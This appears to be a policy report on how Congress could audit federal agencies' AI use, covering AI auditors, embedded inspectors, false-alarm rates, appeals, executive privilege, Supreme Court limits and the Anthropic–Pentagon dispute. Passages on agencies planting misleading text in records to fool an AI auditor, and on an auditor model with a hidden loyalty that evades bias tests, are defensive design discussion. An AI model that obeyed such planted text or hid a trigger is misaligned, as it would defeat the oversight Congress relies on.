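An auditor can detect some gaps from the records it has. If a vendor bills an agency for 10.4 million requests and the agency's log contains 10 million, 400,000 are missing from the log. A log may also mention a file that nobody deposited. Forethought suggests that an auditor ask for anything that seems to be missing and say in its report how satisfied it is with its access. That should work for gaps in a system the auditor knows about, but not for an unknown system with its own vendor and budget.

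Congress could also change who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it must supply the evidence. An audit should presume that officials obeyed the law, but Congress could presume that an agency's records are incomplete until the agency has accounted for every AI system it pays for.

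### Sending people back to look

The best remedy is to send human inspectors into the agency repeatedly. They would talk to staff, look through the computer systems and find uses of AI that the auditor doesn't cover, then turn what they learned into questions for the auditor to ask every week. On each return visit, they would look for anything new and check that the agency was still sending the auditor its real records.

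AI companies have started to admit inspectors like this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, so outsiders should see it and report what they conclude.

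METR's other work for Anthropic suggests how much access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. For an assessment published in November, METR also interviewed staff and studied internal data on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early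 warning threshold. An AI auditor would similarly compare an institution's public statements with its internal evidence.

Readers can't easily check METR's conclusions, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). The redactions show that an institution may remove much of the key evidence even when it invited the inspectors. But this assessment is separate from the embedded team's work, so we can't infer from it how narrow the redactions will be under the new terms.

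### An agency is not a willing company

Anthropic chose to let METR inspect it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. An agency with that option could use it as soon as inspectors found a problem. Officials hiding an unlawful programme also gain nothing from inspection, whereas a company can benefit if customers and investors trust it more afterwards.

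Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models off limits. These exclusions would also matter more in government. If an agency could have withheld privileged documents, inspectors might have missed the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt and the Deloitte report on Horizon.

OpenAI's agreement with another evaluator, Apollo Research, would also be a poor model for Congress. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. But Snider learned how SHAMROCK worked from a conversation with a retired official, and the NSA would have had little reason to confirm it.

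Unlike METR, Congress can legislate, so it could give inspectors access that doesn't depend on the agency's goodwill. The law would have to settle several matters that the companies haven't. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, but Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what* that companies and evaluators have instead discussed having the company's employees watch the embedded teams at work. If an agency's staff watched inspectors in the same way, its employees would probably tell the inspectors very little.

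The law should also keep the agency from choosing its inspectors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point to auditors in other fields who were compromised because the organisation they audited selected, paid or employed them. Long postings create a milder version of this problem, since inspectors may come to see their hosts as colleagues. Cen and Alur note that the European Union bars auditors of the largest online platforms from serving more than ten consecutive years. A much shorter limit would make sense for inspectors who share an office with the staff they inspect.

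Six inspectors in each of the 24 largest agencies would total 144 people, less than 5% of GAO's workforce. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Inspectors might likewise achieve little if no committee read their reports.

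### Ten thousand false alarms

When violations are rare, even an AI auditor with a low error rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agency's AI agents take 10 million actions in a month, such as opening a file or refusing a claim, and 100 of them break the rules. An auditor that detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would catch 95 violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

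AI could check every flag a second time. If the second check kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. People could then review them all.

The table assumes that each review takes two hours and that a reviewer has 150 hours a month.

| | True flags | False flags | Violations missed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 10,000 | 5 | 135 |
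| Two checks with independent errors | 86 | 100 | 14 | 3 |
| Two checks that share many errors | 86 | 5,000 | 14 | 68 |

At $100 an hour, the second check would cut the cost of human review from about $2 million a month to about $37,000.

Those savings depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the first model misreads an agency's abbreviation for "warrant on file", a second copy of the model will probably misread it too. In the table's last row, the second check keeps half of the false flags, and the agency needs 68 reviewers instead of three. A model from another developer would help, particularly if it also looked at different evidence, such as the court's list of warrants. But two developers may train their models on much of the same text, so their errors may not be independent. Staff should measure how many of the first check's actual false flags the second one keeps.

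The missed violations are harder to study. After the first check, five violations remain among almost 10 million unflagged actions. If staff read 10,000 of those actions at random, they would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding any of the five.

Yes-or-no audits produce false alarms too. If a committee tested each of the 445 high-impact civilian systems every month, using the tax example's threshold of one in 1,000, it would run 5,340 tests a year, and chance alone could produce about five false YES answers.

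A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Cen and Alur point out that choosing a threshold means choosing an error rate, so the threshold should reflect what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag wastes two hours if it only sends a document to an inspector general's staff, but it could ruin an innocent official's reputation if the auditor publishes its findings as they arrive, as in Forethought's ambitious version.

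### The right to answer a flag

Forethought suggests that people could answer an accusation by giving more data to the AI systems that made it. This is a sensible first step because someone wrongly flagged can often show the auditor's mistake. If the auditor flags a search of a journalist's messages because it found no warrant, the agency may be able to produce the warrant from another office's files.

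An agency that had broken the law could create evidence to clear itself after the auditor flags it. The auditor should therefore give most weight to documents whose digital fingerprints an outside body received before the flag. If a warrant first appears the day after the flag, someone should call the judge to verify it.

The deadline for appeals could be short, perhaps ten working days for a missing document. After that, the committee would receive the finding with a note that the agency disputed it.

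Individual officials need rights separate from their agency's, because an agency might let a junior employee take the blame rather than hand over a document that embarrassed its leaders. Anyone a finding identifies, by name or by job, should see it before the committee does and be able to reply without the agency's permission. A person with the right clearance should also read the underlying records before anyone accuses an official of wrongdoing. The sealed store would therefore have to open to humans, but only in the few cases where someone's career was at stake.

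### When the agency tries to deceive the auditor

A dishonest agency can study the AI auditor and exploit its weaknesses, perhaps using its own AI, whereas an honest agency's mistakes are random.

Forged records are easier to detect when someone outside the agency has a record of the same event. The Treasury records what an agency paid, courts record which warrants they issued, and people who were refused benefits have the letters. If an auditor compared several of these sources, a forger would have to make them all agree. Records that exist only inside one agency, such as an intelligence analyst's notes, would remain hard to check.

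Text in the records could also mislead the AI model. An open-weight model makes an audit plan easier to trust, but an agency with its own copy can practise misleading it in private. The committee and the agency could instead approve several models and let the sealed program pick one at random for each audit. Each side could also add its own filter for suspicious text, as long as the filter could only raise a warning and couldn't send data out. The law should treat a deliberate attempt to mislead the auditor as a violation in itself.

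Sealed chips also have weaknesses, and some may be discovered only after a system has been running for years. A flaw might let someone read the records or change the answer. Keeping the machine in a room that neither side can enter alone would make both harder. Important audits could run on chips from two manufacturers, which would help reveal a changed answer. But this would not prevent a leak, and it would give a thief two machines to attack.

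### Whose auditor is it?

An auditor can work perfectly and still mislead Congress if it measures the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues describe how the US standards agency regularly tested facial recognition software but didn't measure how accuracy varied between demographic groups until 2019. So for years it missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people.

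A committee's majority could choose the wrong question on purpose. If it supported the president, it could order an audit the agency was sure to pass and advertise the result. Companies already do this. Clearview AI said that its facial recognition was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced lawsuits over how it had collected people's photographs. If the majority opposed the president, it could ask only about the president's favourite programmes, or look for officials who had donated to the other party.

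Ordinary errors would be even easier to use against an agency. If an agency decides a million claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong, an AI auditor could find up to 10,000 mistakes, and a hostile chairman could read out a new one every day. Forethought warns that someone could use an auditor this way to ruin a department with a normal error rate. Committees should publish errors as a rate, next to the rate for earlier years or for the staff who did the job before AI. A 1% error rate would be an improvement if human staff used to get 3% of cases wrong.

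Some rules could limit partisan use:

- The committee publishes every question with its answer, unless the question itself is secret.
- Questions concern official actions, and never employees' opinions or political donations.
- A question about one president's programme also covers the same programme under the previous president, where the records exist.
- The minority writes a fixed share of the questions, perhaps a third, and receives every answer at the same time as the majority.

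The minority's share matters most when the president's party controls Congress, because the majority may then prefer not to ask anything. The minority could misuse its questions too, so the same limits should apply to both parties. A chamber might also take the share away, as the House majority did when it suspended the minority's power to force votes on resolutions of inquiry. Having GAO run the minority's questions would make that harder, if GAO remained independent. Both parties have a selfish reason to accept such a rule, since each can expect to be in the minority again.

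The model could also favour one side. Staff could test for this by swapping the names of the parties and presidents in 1,000 case files. If the auditor raises noticeably more flags on one version of the files, it is biased. But a model with a hidden loyalty could pass if the files didn't contain whatever triggers it. As a stronger safeguard, each party could choose a model, and the sealed program would run both. When the models disagreed, cleared staff from both parties would read the records.

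Even a fair auditor may not persuade people who can't see its evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards for advanced AI if they have to rely on opaque judgement. A YES from a sealed computer, with no explanation, is very opaque. Cotra also finds that AI companies rarely make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Government auditors have an easier task because a claim like "No search without a warrant" can be cleanly verified. People need to trust the model's opinion less when an audit depends more on a precise rule like this one.

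### What a pilot should test

Before Congress relies on an AI auditor's answers, it should set pass marks for a pilot and publish them. Otherwise supporters could call almost any result a success.

Closed cases are a good place to start testing an AI auditor, but a model may have read about Enron or Horizon during its training, so it could seem to detect wrongdoing that it merely remembered. Old inspector general investigations whose files never became public would be a fairer test. Half of the cases should be ones in which investigators cleared the agency, because an auditor that finds wrongdoing in every file would score perfectly on a test made up only of scandals.

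Staff could measure how often the auditor misses violations by adding invented ones to a copy of real records. Using a copy would ensure that nobody lost a benefit because of the test, and staff wouldn't tell the auditor's developers what they had planted. If staff planted 59 violations and the auditor caught them all, they could be 95% confident that it detected at least 95% of violations of that kind, because an auditor with a lower detection rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching every one. The result wouldn't apply to kinds of violation that staff hadn't thought of, so a separate team should try to deceive the auditor in its own ways.

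The pilot should also measure false alarms on an ordinary month of records and count the hours people spend reviewing them. Some flagged officials should go through the full appeal process to see whether an innocent person can clear their name by the deadline.

Finally, staff should remove some records without telling the auditor or the human inspectors. They could start with a few hundred log entries and then hide an entire AI system. The auditor might notice the missing entries, but the inspectors would probably have to find the missing system. If the inspectors can't find it even when the agency is cooperating with the test, Congress shouldn't treat a NO as evidence about an uncooperative agency.

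## Can the executive branch refuse to let Congress look?

An agency can avoid an audit by openly refusing to take part, and it may be able to keep refusing for years. Presidents have legal grounds for withholding some records, and courts can be slow to reject even weak claims. Congress could require audits by law before a dispute arises, but the Supreme Court has limited what such a law can do and who can run the audits.

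### Executive privilege

Executive privilege is the president's right to keep some information from Congress and the courts. The Constitution doesn't mention it, but in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) the Supreme Court accepted that presidents need confidentiality to get frank advice. The Court still ordered Richard Nixon to hand over White House tapes for a criminal trial.

The Supreme Court has never decided how executive privilege applies when a committee wants official records. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on this question in 1974, when the Senate's Watergate committee sought some of Nixon's tapes. It required the committee to show that the tapes were "demonstrably critical" to its work. The committee lost, partly because a House committee already had copies.

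The privilege is strongest for communications between a president and close advisers. If Garcia and Raskin subpoena President Trump's conversations with Grok, they will probably face a privilege claim, and a court would then have to decide whether a chatbot counts as an adviser.

Agencies more often make a deliberative process claim, which covers the drafts and opinions that officials produce before a decision. It is meant to let staff argue more freely, without expecting their words to become public. The claim generally doesn't cover facts, and courts can set it aside when there is evidence of misconduct.

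An agency could claim privilege over much of an AI agent's log. The claim would be weak for the agent's own drafts and reasoning, because software doesn't soften its advice for fear of a hearing. It would be stronger for an official's instructions to the agent, which show what the official was thinking. Records of which files the agent opened look like plain facts rather than deliberation. All of this is untested, so an agency could fight over each kind of record separately.

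Most disputes end in a compromise. A committee asks for everything, the agency offers a briefing, and they settle on something in between, such as letting staff read documents at the agency without taking copies. Courts encourage this. In the 1970s, a House subcommittee subpoenaed FBI letters asking AT&T to help with wiretaps that no judge had approved. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The D.C. Circuit declined to rule for either side and steered them towards a compromise, in which Congress would work from edited memos and somebody would check a sample against the originals. An AI auditor would give the two sides another such compromise to consider.

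### Enforcing a subpoena

When bargaining fails, a chamber has three options, which Garvey and Stiff list as criminal contempt, inherent contempt and lawsuits.

Congress relies on the Justice Department to prosecute criminal contempt. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding records about Fast and Furious, an operation in which federal agents let suspected smugglers buy guns. Holder's own department declined to prosecute him because President Obama had claimed executive privilege.

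Inherent contempt means the chamber punishes the offender itself, traditionally by sending an officer to arrest them. Neither chamber has done this since 1935, and few members want a congressional officer to confront a Cabinet secretary's bodyguards. A fine would avoid that confrontation. In July 2024 the House narrowly rejected a plan to fine a later attorney general $10,000 a day, so no court has had to decide whether a chamber can fine an official.

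That leaves lawsuits, which are slow. House committees have waited a long time in several recent disputes. The Senate faces another obstacle, because the 1978 law that lets it sue over subpoenas doesn't cover officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

| What the committee wanted | Request or subpoena | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House testimony on the firing of federal prosecutors | June 2007 | Agreement, March 2009 |
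| Fast and Furious records | October 2011 | Documents, April 2016 |
| President Trump's tax returns | April 2019 | Documents, November 2022 |
| Testimony from Trump's former White House counsel | April 2019 | Interview, June 2021 |

In three of these cases, the president had left office by the time the committee got its result. House subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends. A subpoena issued by the new majority in February 2027 would expire 23 months later, and only the dispute over the prosecutors ended that quickly. A later House can reissue it, but only if its majority still wants the records.

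Getting the tax returns took more than three years, even though by law the Treasury "shall" give them to the tax committees on request. A law that requires AI audits could meet the same resistance, so it should set deadlines and specify which court hears disputes.

### Who controls classified information?

Presidents set the rules for classified information by executive order, and agencies decide who gets a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker at a submarine base, the Supreme Court said that this authority comes mainly from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Government lawyers cite the case when they argue that Congress can't force the president to share secrets.

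But *Egan* concerned one man's clearance, and the Court left room for Congress to make different rules. Congress has made such rules for nuclear weapons data, and it requires intelligence agencies to inform its intelligence committees. The Supreme Court has never decided how far Congress can go if a president objects.

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one, and executive agencies run the background checks. An agency could therefore offer to brief members without their aides. That would seriously handicap an inquiry into AI, because an aide may be the only one who knows what to ask.

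### What *Chadha* forbids

For fifty years Congress could use the legislative veto to control the powers it gave to agencies. A law would grant a power but let one or both chambers, or even a committee, cancel a particular use of it without the president's signature. Hundreds of laws contained a legislative veto when the Supreme Court struck it down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa. An immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause extreme hardship. The House then overruled the decision for Chadha and five others, without a debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held that the House had changed Chadha's legal rights, which Congress can do only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

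So Congress can't pass a law that lets a committee chair switch off an agency's AI when an auditor answers YES. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) sets out what Congress can still do.

Congress can make the executive branch report a plan and then wait before acting, as it did with the Iran nuclear agreement. The Court mentioned such waiting periods with approval in *Chadha* itself. For example, an agency might have to give 45 days' notice before letting an AI agent refuse benefits without human approval, and run only a small trial in the meantime. Congress can add fast-track rules that guarantee a quick vote on blocking the plan. But the president can veto a measure that blocks it, so stopping a plan the president likes would usually take two-thirds of both chambers. Requiring Congress's approval first would give Congress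 the advantage instead.

A law can also give a power an expiry date. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, has one. In June 2026 President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official known for accusing the president's opponents of mortgage fraud, as acting intelligence chief. Democrats blocked an extension of Section 702 largely in protest, as McDaniel (2026) explains in *Trump nominates Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*. Trump soon nominated Clayton, whom senior Democrats considered more qualified. The authority was still lapsed on 15 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Jay Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026). McDaniel thought the lapse would probably make little practical difference. Still, an agency that needs Congress to renew its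 authority to use an AI system has a reason to answer Congress's questions about it.

Congress has also kept writing legislative vetoes into law, nearly 1,000 between the *Chadha* decision and the end of 2013. Agencies often comply because the committees control their budgets. Relying on these vetoes in AI laws is risky, because courts usually strike out the veto and leave the rest of the law in place, so the agency would keep its new power without the check. Congress can avoid this by specifying in the law that the power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

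### Can Congress's own auditor give orders?

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law that required GAO's head, the Comptroller General, to work out budget cuts that the president then had to make. Congress can remove the Comptroller General, so the Supreme Court treated him as part of the legislative branch and held that he could not carry out the law.

The Court rejected the defenders' argument that the Comptroller General's job under the law was mechanical, because he had to judge facts and interpret the law. *Bowsher* suggests that the same reasoning would apply to AI if a test's result automatically forced an agency to act, because somebody at GAO would have chosen the model, set the threshold and handled the appeals. Those decisions would probably defeat the likely defense that the auditor only runs an agreed test and nobody in Congress is deciding anything.

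GAO can delay a contract, though. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to GAO, and the agency must then usually stop work on the contract for up to 100 days while GAO reviews the award. Two appeals courts upheld this arrangement in the 1980s. The delay was short, the agency could override it for urgent reasons, and GAO could only recommend a remedy.

The D.C. Circuit was stricter in *Hechinger* (1994), which concerned a board that reviewed plans for Washington's airports and consisted mostly of members of Congress. The board could delay a plan, and the airport authority couldn't override it. The court found this unconstitutional. It distinguished the contract rule, under which an outside company starts the process, because the airport board could start a delay itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on delays of this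 kind.

### What *Slaughter* changed

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal unless they neglected their duties or did something wrong. The Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which issues rules for businesses and takes them to court. The majority held that these are executive powers and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone at that level who exercises them.

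According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably covers the leaders of dozens of agencies but leaves gaps that matter for watchdogs. The Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends, but it did say that an agency exercises that power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. A body that only examines the government and reports what it finds might fall outside that description. The Court also didn't decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

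On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI watchdog would not have.

Caputo reads *Slaughter* as an attempt to make responsibility clearer, since voters know whom to blame if the president controls everything. That argument has some force, but *Slaughter* also makes information from outside the president's control more valuable, because the president can now dismiss more of the people who might supply it.

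### Three places to put an AI auditor

Congress could have GAO or an inspector general run the auditor, or require agencies to build it into their own systems. Each design would face different objections.

| Who runs it | Main objection | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | An arm of Congress can't give an agency orders (*Bowsher*) | Whether GAO may run software inside an agency's systems or pause an AI use |
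| Inspector general | The president can dismiss the inspector general, and some agency heads can stop an investigation | Whether Congress can protect watchdogs that only report |
| The agency, as a law requires | Officials who answer to the president control the auditor | Whether findings can go to Congress before the president can claim privilege |

GAO would be the most independent of the three. Reading records and reporting on them is ordinary oversight, so *Chadha* and *Bowsher* would be a problem only if GAO tried to make an agency do something. GAO's weakness is its limited access to records. It can sue for them, but not for those about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. The president or OMB's director can also block a lawsuit over some deliberative records by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's work.

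GAO might lose even where it is allowed to sue. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General hadn't suffered the kind of injury required to sue. GAO didn't appeal. A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require agencies to answer GAO's questions on budget law. A similar duty for AI records would help, though GAO would still need a way to enforce it.

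GAO could pause a harmful AI system under a procedure modeled on the contract rule. If an AI agent refused someone benefits, that person could protest to GAO, and the agency would have to suspend that use of the agent for up to 100 days while GAO's auditor checked it. The agency's head could override the pause in writing. If GAO's auditor started the pause itself after a weekly scan, the arrangement would more closely resemble the airport board.

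Agencies have objected to inspectors general reading their files, though they have less reason to because inspectors general belong to the executive branch. In 2015 the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that its inspector general couldn't always see wiretap and grand jury material, and Congress passed a law the next year to strengthen inspectors general's access. The heads of several departments, including Defense, can still stop an inspector general's work on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump has done repeatedly. Inspectors general appointed by agency heads may be safer from dismissal, but that depends on a question *Slaughter* left open.

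Building the auditor into an agency's systems fits best with the Supreme Court's decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies work, such as the requirement to consult the public before issuing a regulation. A law could likewise forbid an AI agent from deciding a claim unless the auditor is running. Caputo proposes a related measure, a dossier on each AI system that would become part of the official record behind a decision.

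People outside Congress could enforce such a rule. A court can set aside a decision if the agency skipped a required step, so a claimant could challenge a refusal that the auditor had never checked. Such challenges would help much less with secret surveillance, since the people affected may never know about it, and wouldn't cover the president's own use of AI.

The built-in auditor's main legal problem would arise if it sent its findings straight to a committee. Justice Department lawyers have argued since at least 1982 that Congress can't make officials send it reports without letting their superiors review them first, and they could raise the same objection to the auditor. Congress could give the president a short period to claim privilege before the auditor releases a finding. The White House is resisting even a duty to keep records. *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (Foretek,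 2026) describes appeals judges pressing a government lawyer in October over the government's attempt to do away with the Presidential Records Act.

All three designs also need people who can visit the agency and look for systems that the auditor doesn't cover. Agencies have turned away members of Congress on several occasions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Site Visits, Information Gathering, and Oversight by Members of Congress* (2025). A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Congressional Oversight and Agency Access Act* (2026), would let members and their staff into public buildings during business hours, but inspectors would also need the right to examine the computers.

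The most defensible arrangement is probably for a law to require each agency to run the auditor, and for GAO to check the results and report to Congress. Neither GAO nor a committee would be able to give the agency orders.

### The double black box

Oversight is hardest in defence and intelligence, where official secrecy surrounds AI that is itself opaque. Ashley Deeks calls this the "double black box". She writes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that even the officials who use the AI can't fully see how it reaches its recommendations. A committee that gets past the secrecy may therefore find that nobody can explain the decision.

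Congress's existing rules are written for cases where there is a decision to report. The president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Covert actions are secret operations meant to influence events abroad, and the president must approve each one in writing and normally tell the committees before it starts. In extraordinary cases the president can tell only eight congressional leaders, or tell Congress afterwards and explain the delay. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered officials not to tell Congress, which found out that November after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

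Military rules allow the executive branch to notify Congress after the event. The president has 48 hours to report sending forces into hostilities, and the Pentagon has 48 hours to report certain cyber operations. Those deadlines made sense when an operation took days. An AI system could finish an attack within minutes, as in Rozenshtein's example, so Congress could receive notice on time and still have no chance to influence the attack.

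The rules also fit poorly with AI that runs continuously. They presume separate, identifiable actions, as Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. A system that supports commanders around the clock may produce thousands of recommendations, and Congress would have to say which ones it wants to hear about. Congress may not even know that analysts used AI to write an important intelligence report.

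Congress could avoid both problems by requiring officials to notify it when they give an AI system a new power, such as permission to launch a cyberattack without human approval. A person makes that decision on a particular day, usually long before the system acts, so the intelligence and armed services committees could question it while there was still time to change it. The committees would need technical staff with clearances, and Deeks suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent experts.

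Better rules won't help if members of Congress don't want to use them. Patel, summarising Deeks, notes that both parties see AI as essential to competing with China, which gives them little reason to slow the agencies down.

### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest thing the United States has to an independent check on secret programmes from inside the executive branch. Its members can examine classified data, and it has played a major part in revealing violations of the Section 702 rules. Deeks suggests a similar board for national security AI.

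The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is barely working. It should have five members and needs three for a quorum to do its oversight work. President Trump removed its Democrats in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board couldn't open or close projects, although staff could continue existing ones. In September 2025, PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that the board still lacked a quorum.

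In April 2026 the staff published a report that mostly praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' information. Critics said that one member chosen by the president couldn't provide independent oversight (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). The report's conclusions could be correct, but they can't reassure anyone who doubted the programme, because a president had removed everyone likely to disagree.

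Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a district judge ruled in May 2025 that their dismissals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit put that ruling on hold and later waited for the decision in *Slaughter*. In November 2026, their lawyer told the court that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent when it moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

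Congress should watch this case before it creates a board for AI. The privacy board reviews programmes and gives advice but doesn't regulate businesses, so the case could show whether *Slaughter* applies to watchdogs that only report. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way to limit presidential control, because an agency with too few members can't act. But the case also shows that a president can use such a rule to stop a watchdog's work, by dismissing members and not replacing them.

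### Would a sealed answer change the law?

An AI auditor that reveals only YES or NO should weaken some legal claims to secrecy. Courts weigh the harm of disclosure against the need for the information, and a one-word answer reduces the harm. In United States v. Nixon, the Supreme Court doubted that letting a judge inspect the tapes in private would do much damage to confidentiality. A committee could argue that a program that keeps none of the information it inspects would do even less damage than a judge.

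The argument works best against claims of deliberative process privilege. If a committee asks whether an AI agent used political criteria to select tax returns, the answer doesn't reveal which official suggested what. The argument works less well when the answer itself is the secret, for example if the question is whether the president asked a chatbot about prosecuting a particular rival.

The argument is weaker still for classified information. The Nixon ruling set military and diplomatic secrets apart. Under the classification rules, a new document that restates classified information is also classified, so an agency could argue that a program's YES is classified if the program derived it from secret files. The intelligence committees could still receive that answer, but the president would claim the right to decide who else could. It is also unsettled whether a sealed program that reads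 a secret file has been given "access" to it in the legal sense.

Sealed answers could even hurt Congress in court. The Watergate committee lost its suit for the tapes partly because another committee had them. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), which concerned a president's personal papers, the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress could get what it needed elsewhere. An agency could argue that a committee with an AI auditor no longer needs the documents. Any law that creates an auditor should state that using it doesn't limit a committee's right to the records.

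Some refusals have little to do with secrecy. The VA and the Small Business Administration didn't respond to GAO's audit of DOGE, and an auditor can't use a sealed computer to get answers about records that an agency never deposits. The sealed computer also doesn't help with the objection that Congress is interfering with the president's control of the executive branch, because that objection applies however little the auditor reveals.

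In practice the effect could be larger, because most disputes end in bargaining. An agency that rejects a YES-or-NO audit of thousands of cases will find it harder to say that it is only protecting individuals' privacy or its sources. In an encouraging precedent described by Patel, Congress required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release. The government then published parts of opinions about programmes it had long kept hidden, which showed that it could reveal more than its earlier secrecy suggested.

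## Should Congress approve high-risk uses of AI before they begin?

The government published those surveillance opinions only after the programmes they described had been running in secret. Logs, auditors and subpoenas also show Congress only what an AI system has already done. Finding out afterwards is enough when an agency can undo the harm, for example by paying a benefit it wrongly refused, but not when AI agents have already searched millions of people's messages.

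Courts often can't repair such harm either. Legal immunity protects officials from many lawsuits, and a president can pardon those who commit crimes, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It is also harder for Congress to stop a system than to refuse to approve it, because the president can veto a law that would end it.

### The fight over Claude

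In 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought over limits on military use of AI that Congress had never set. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the department always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), so it had no technical way to enforce those terms.

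In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over the military.

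On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise sensitive systems, or use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws.

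Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked these measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, didn't fit Anthropic. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Under the ruling, the department can still choose another supplier.

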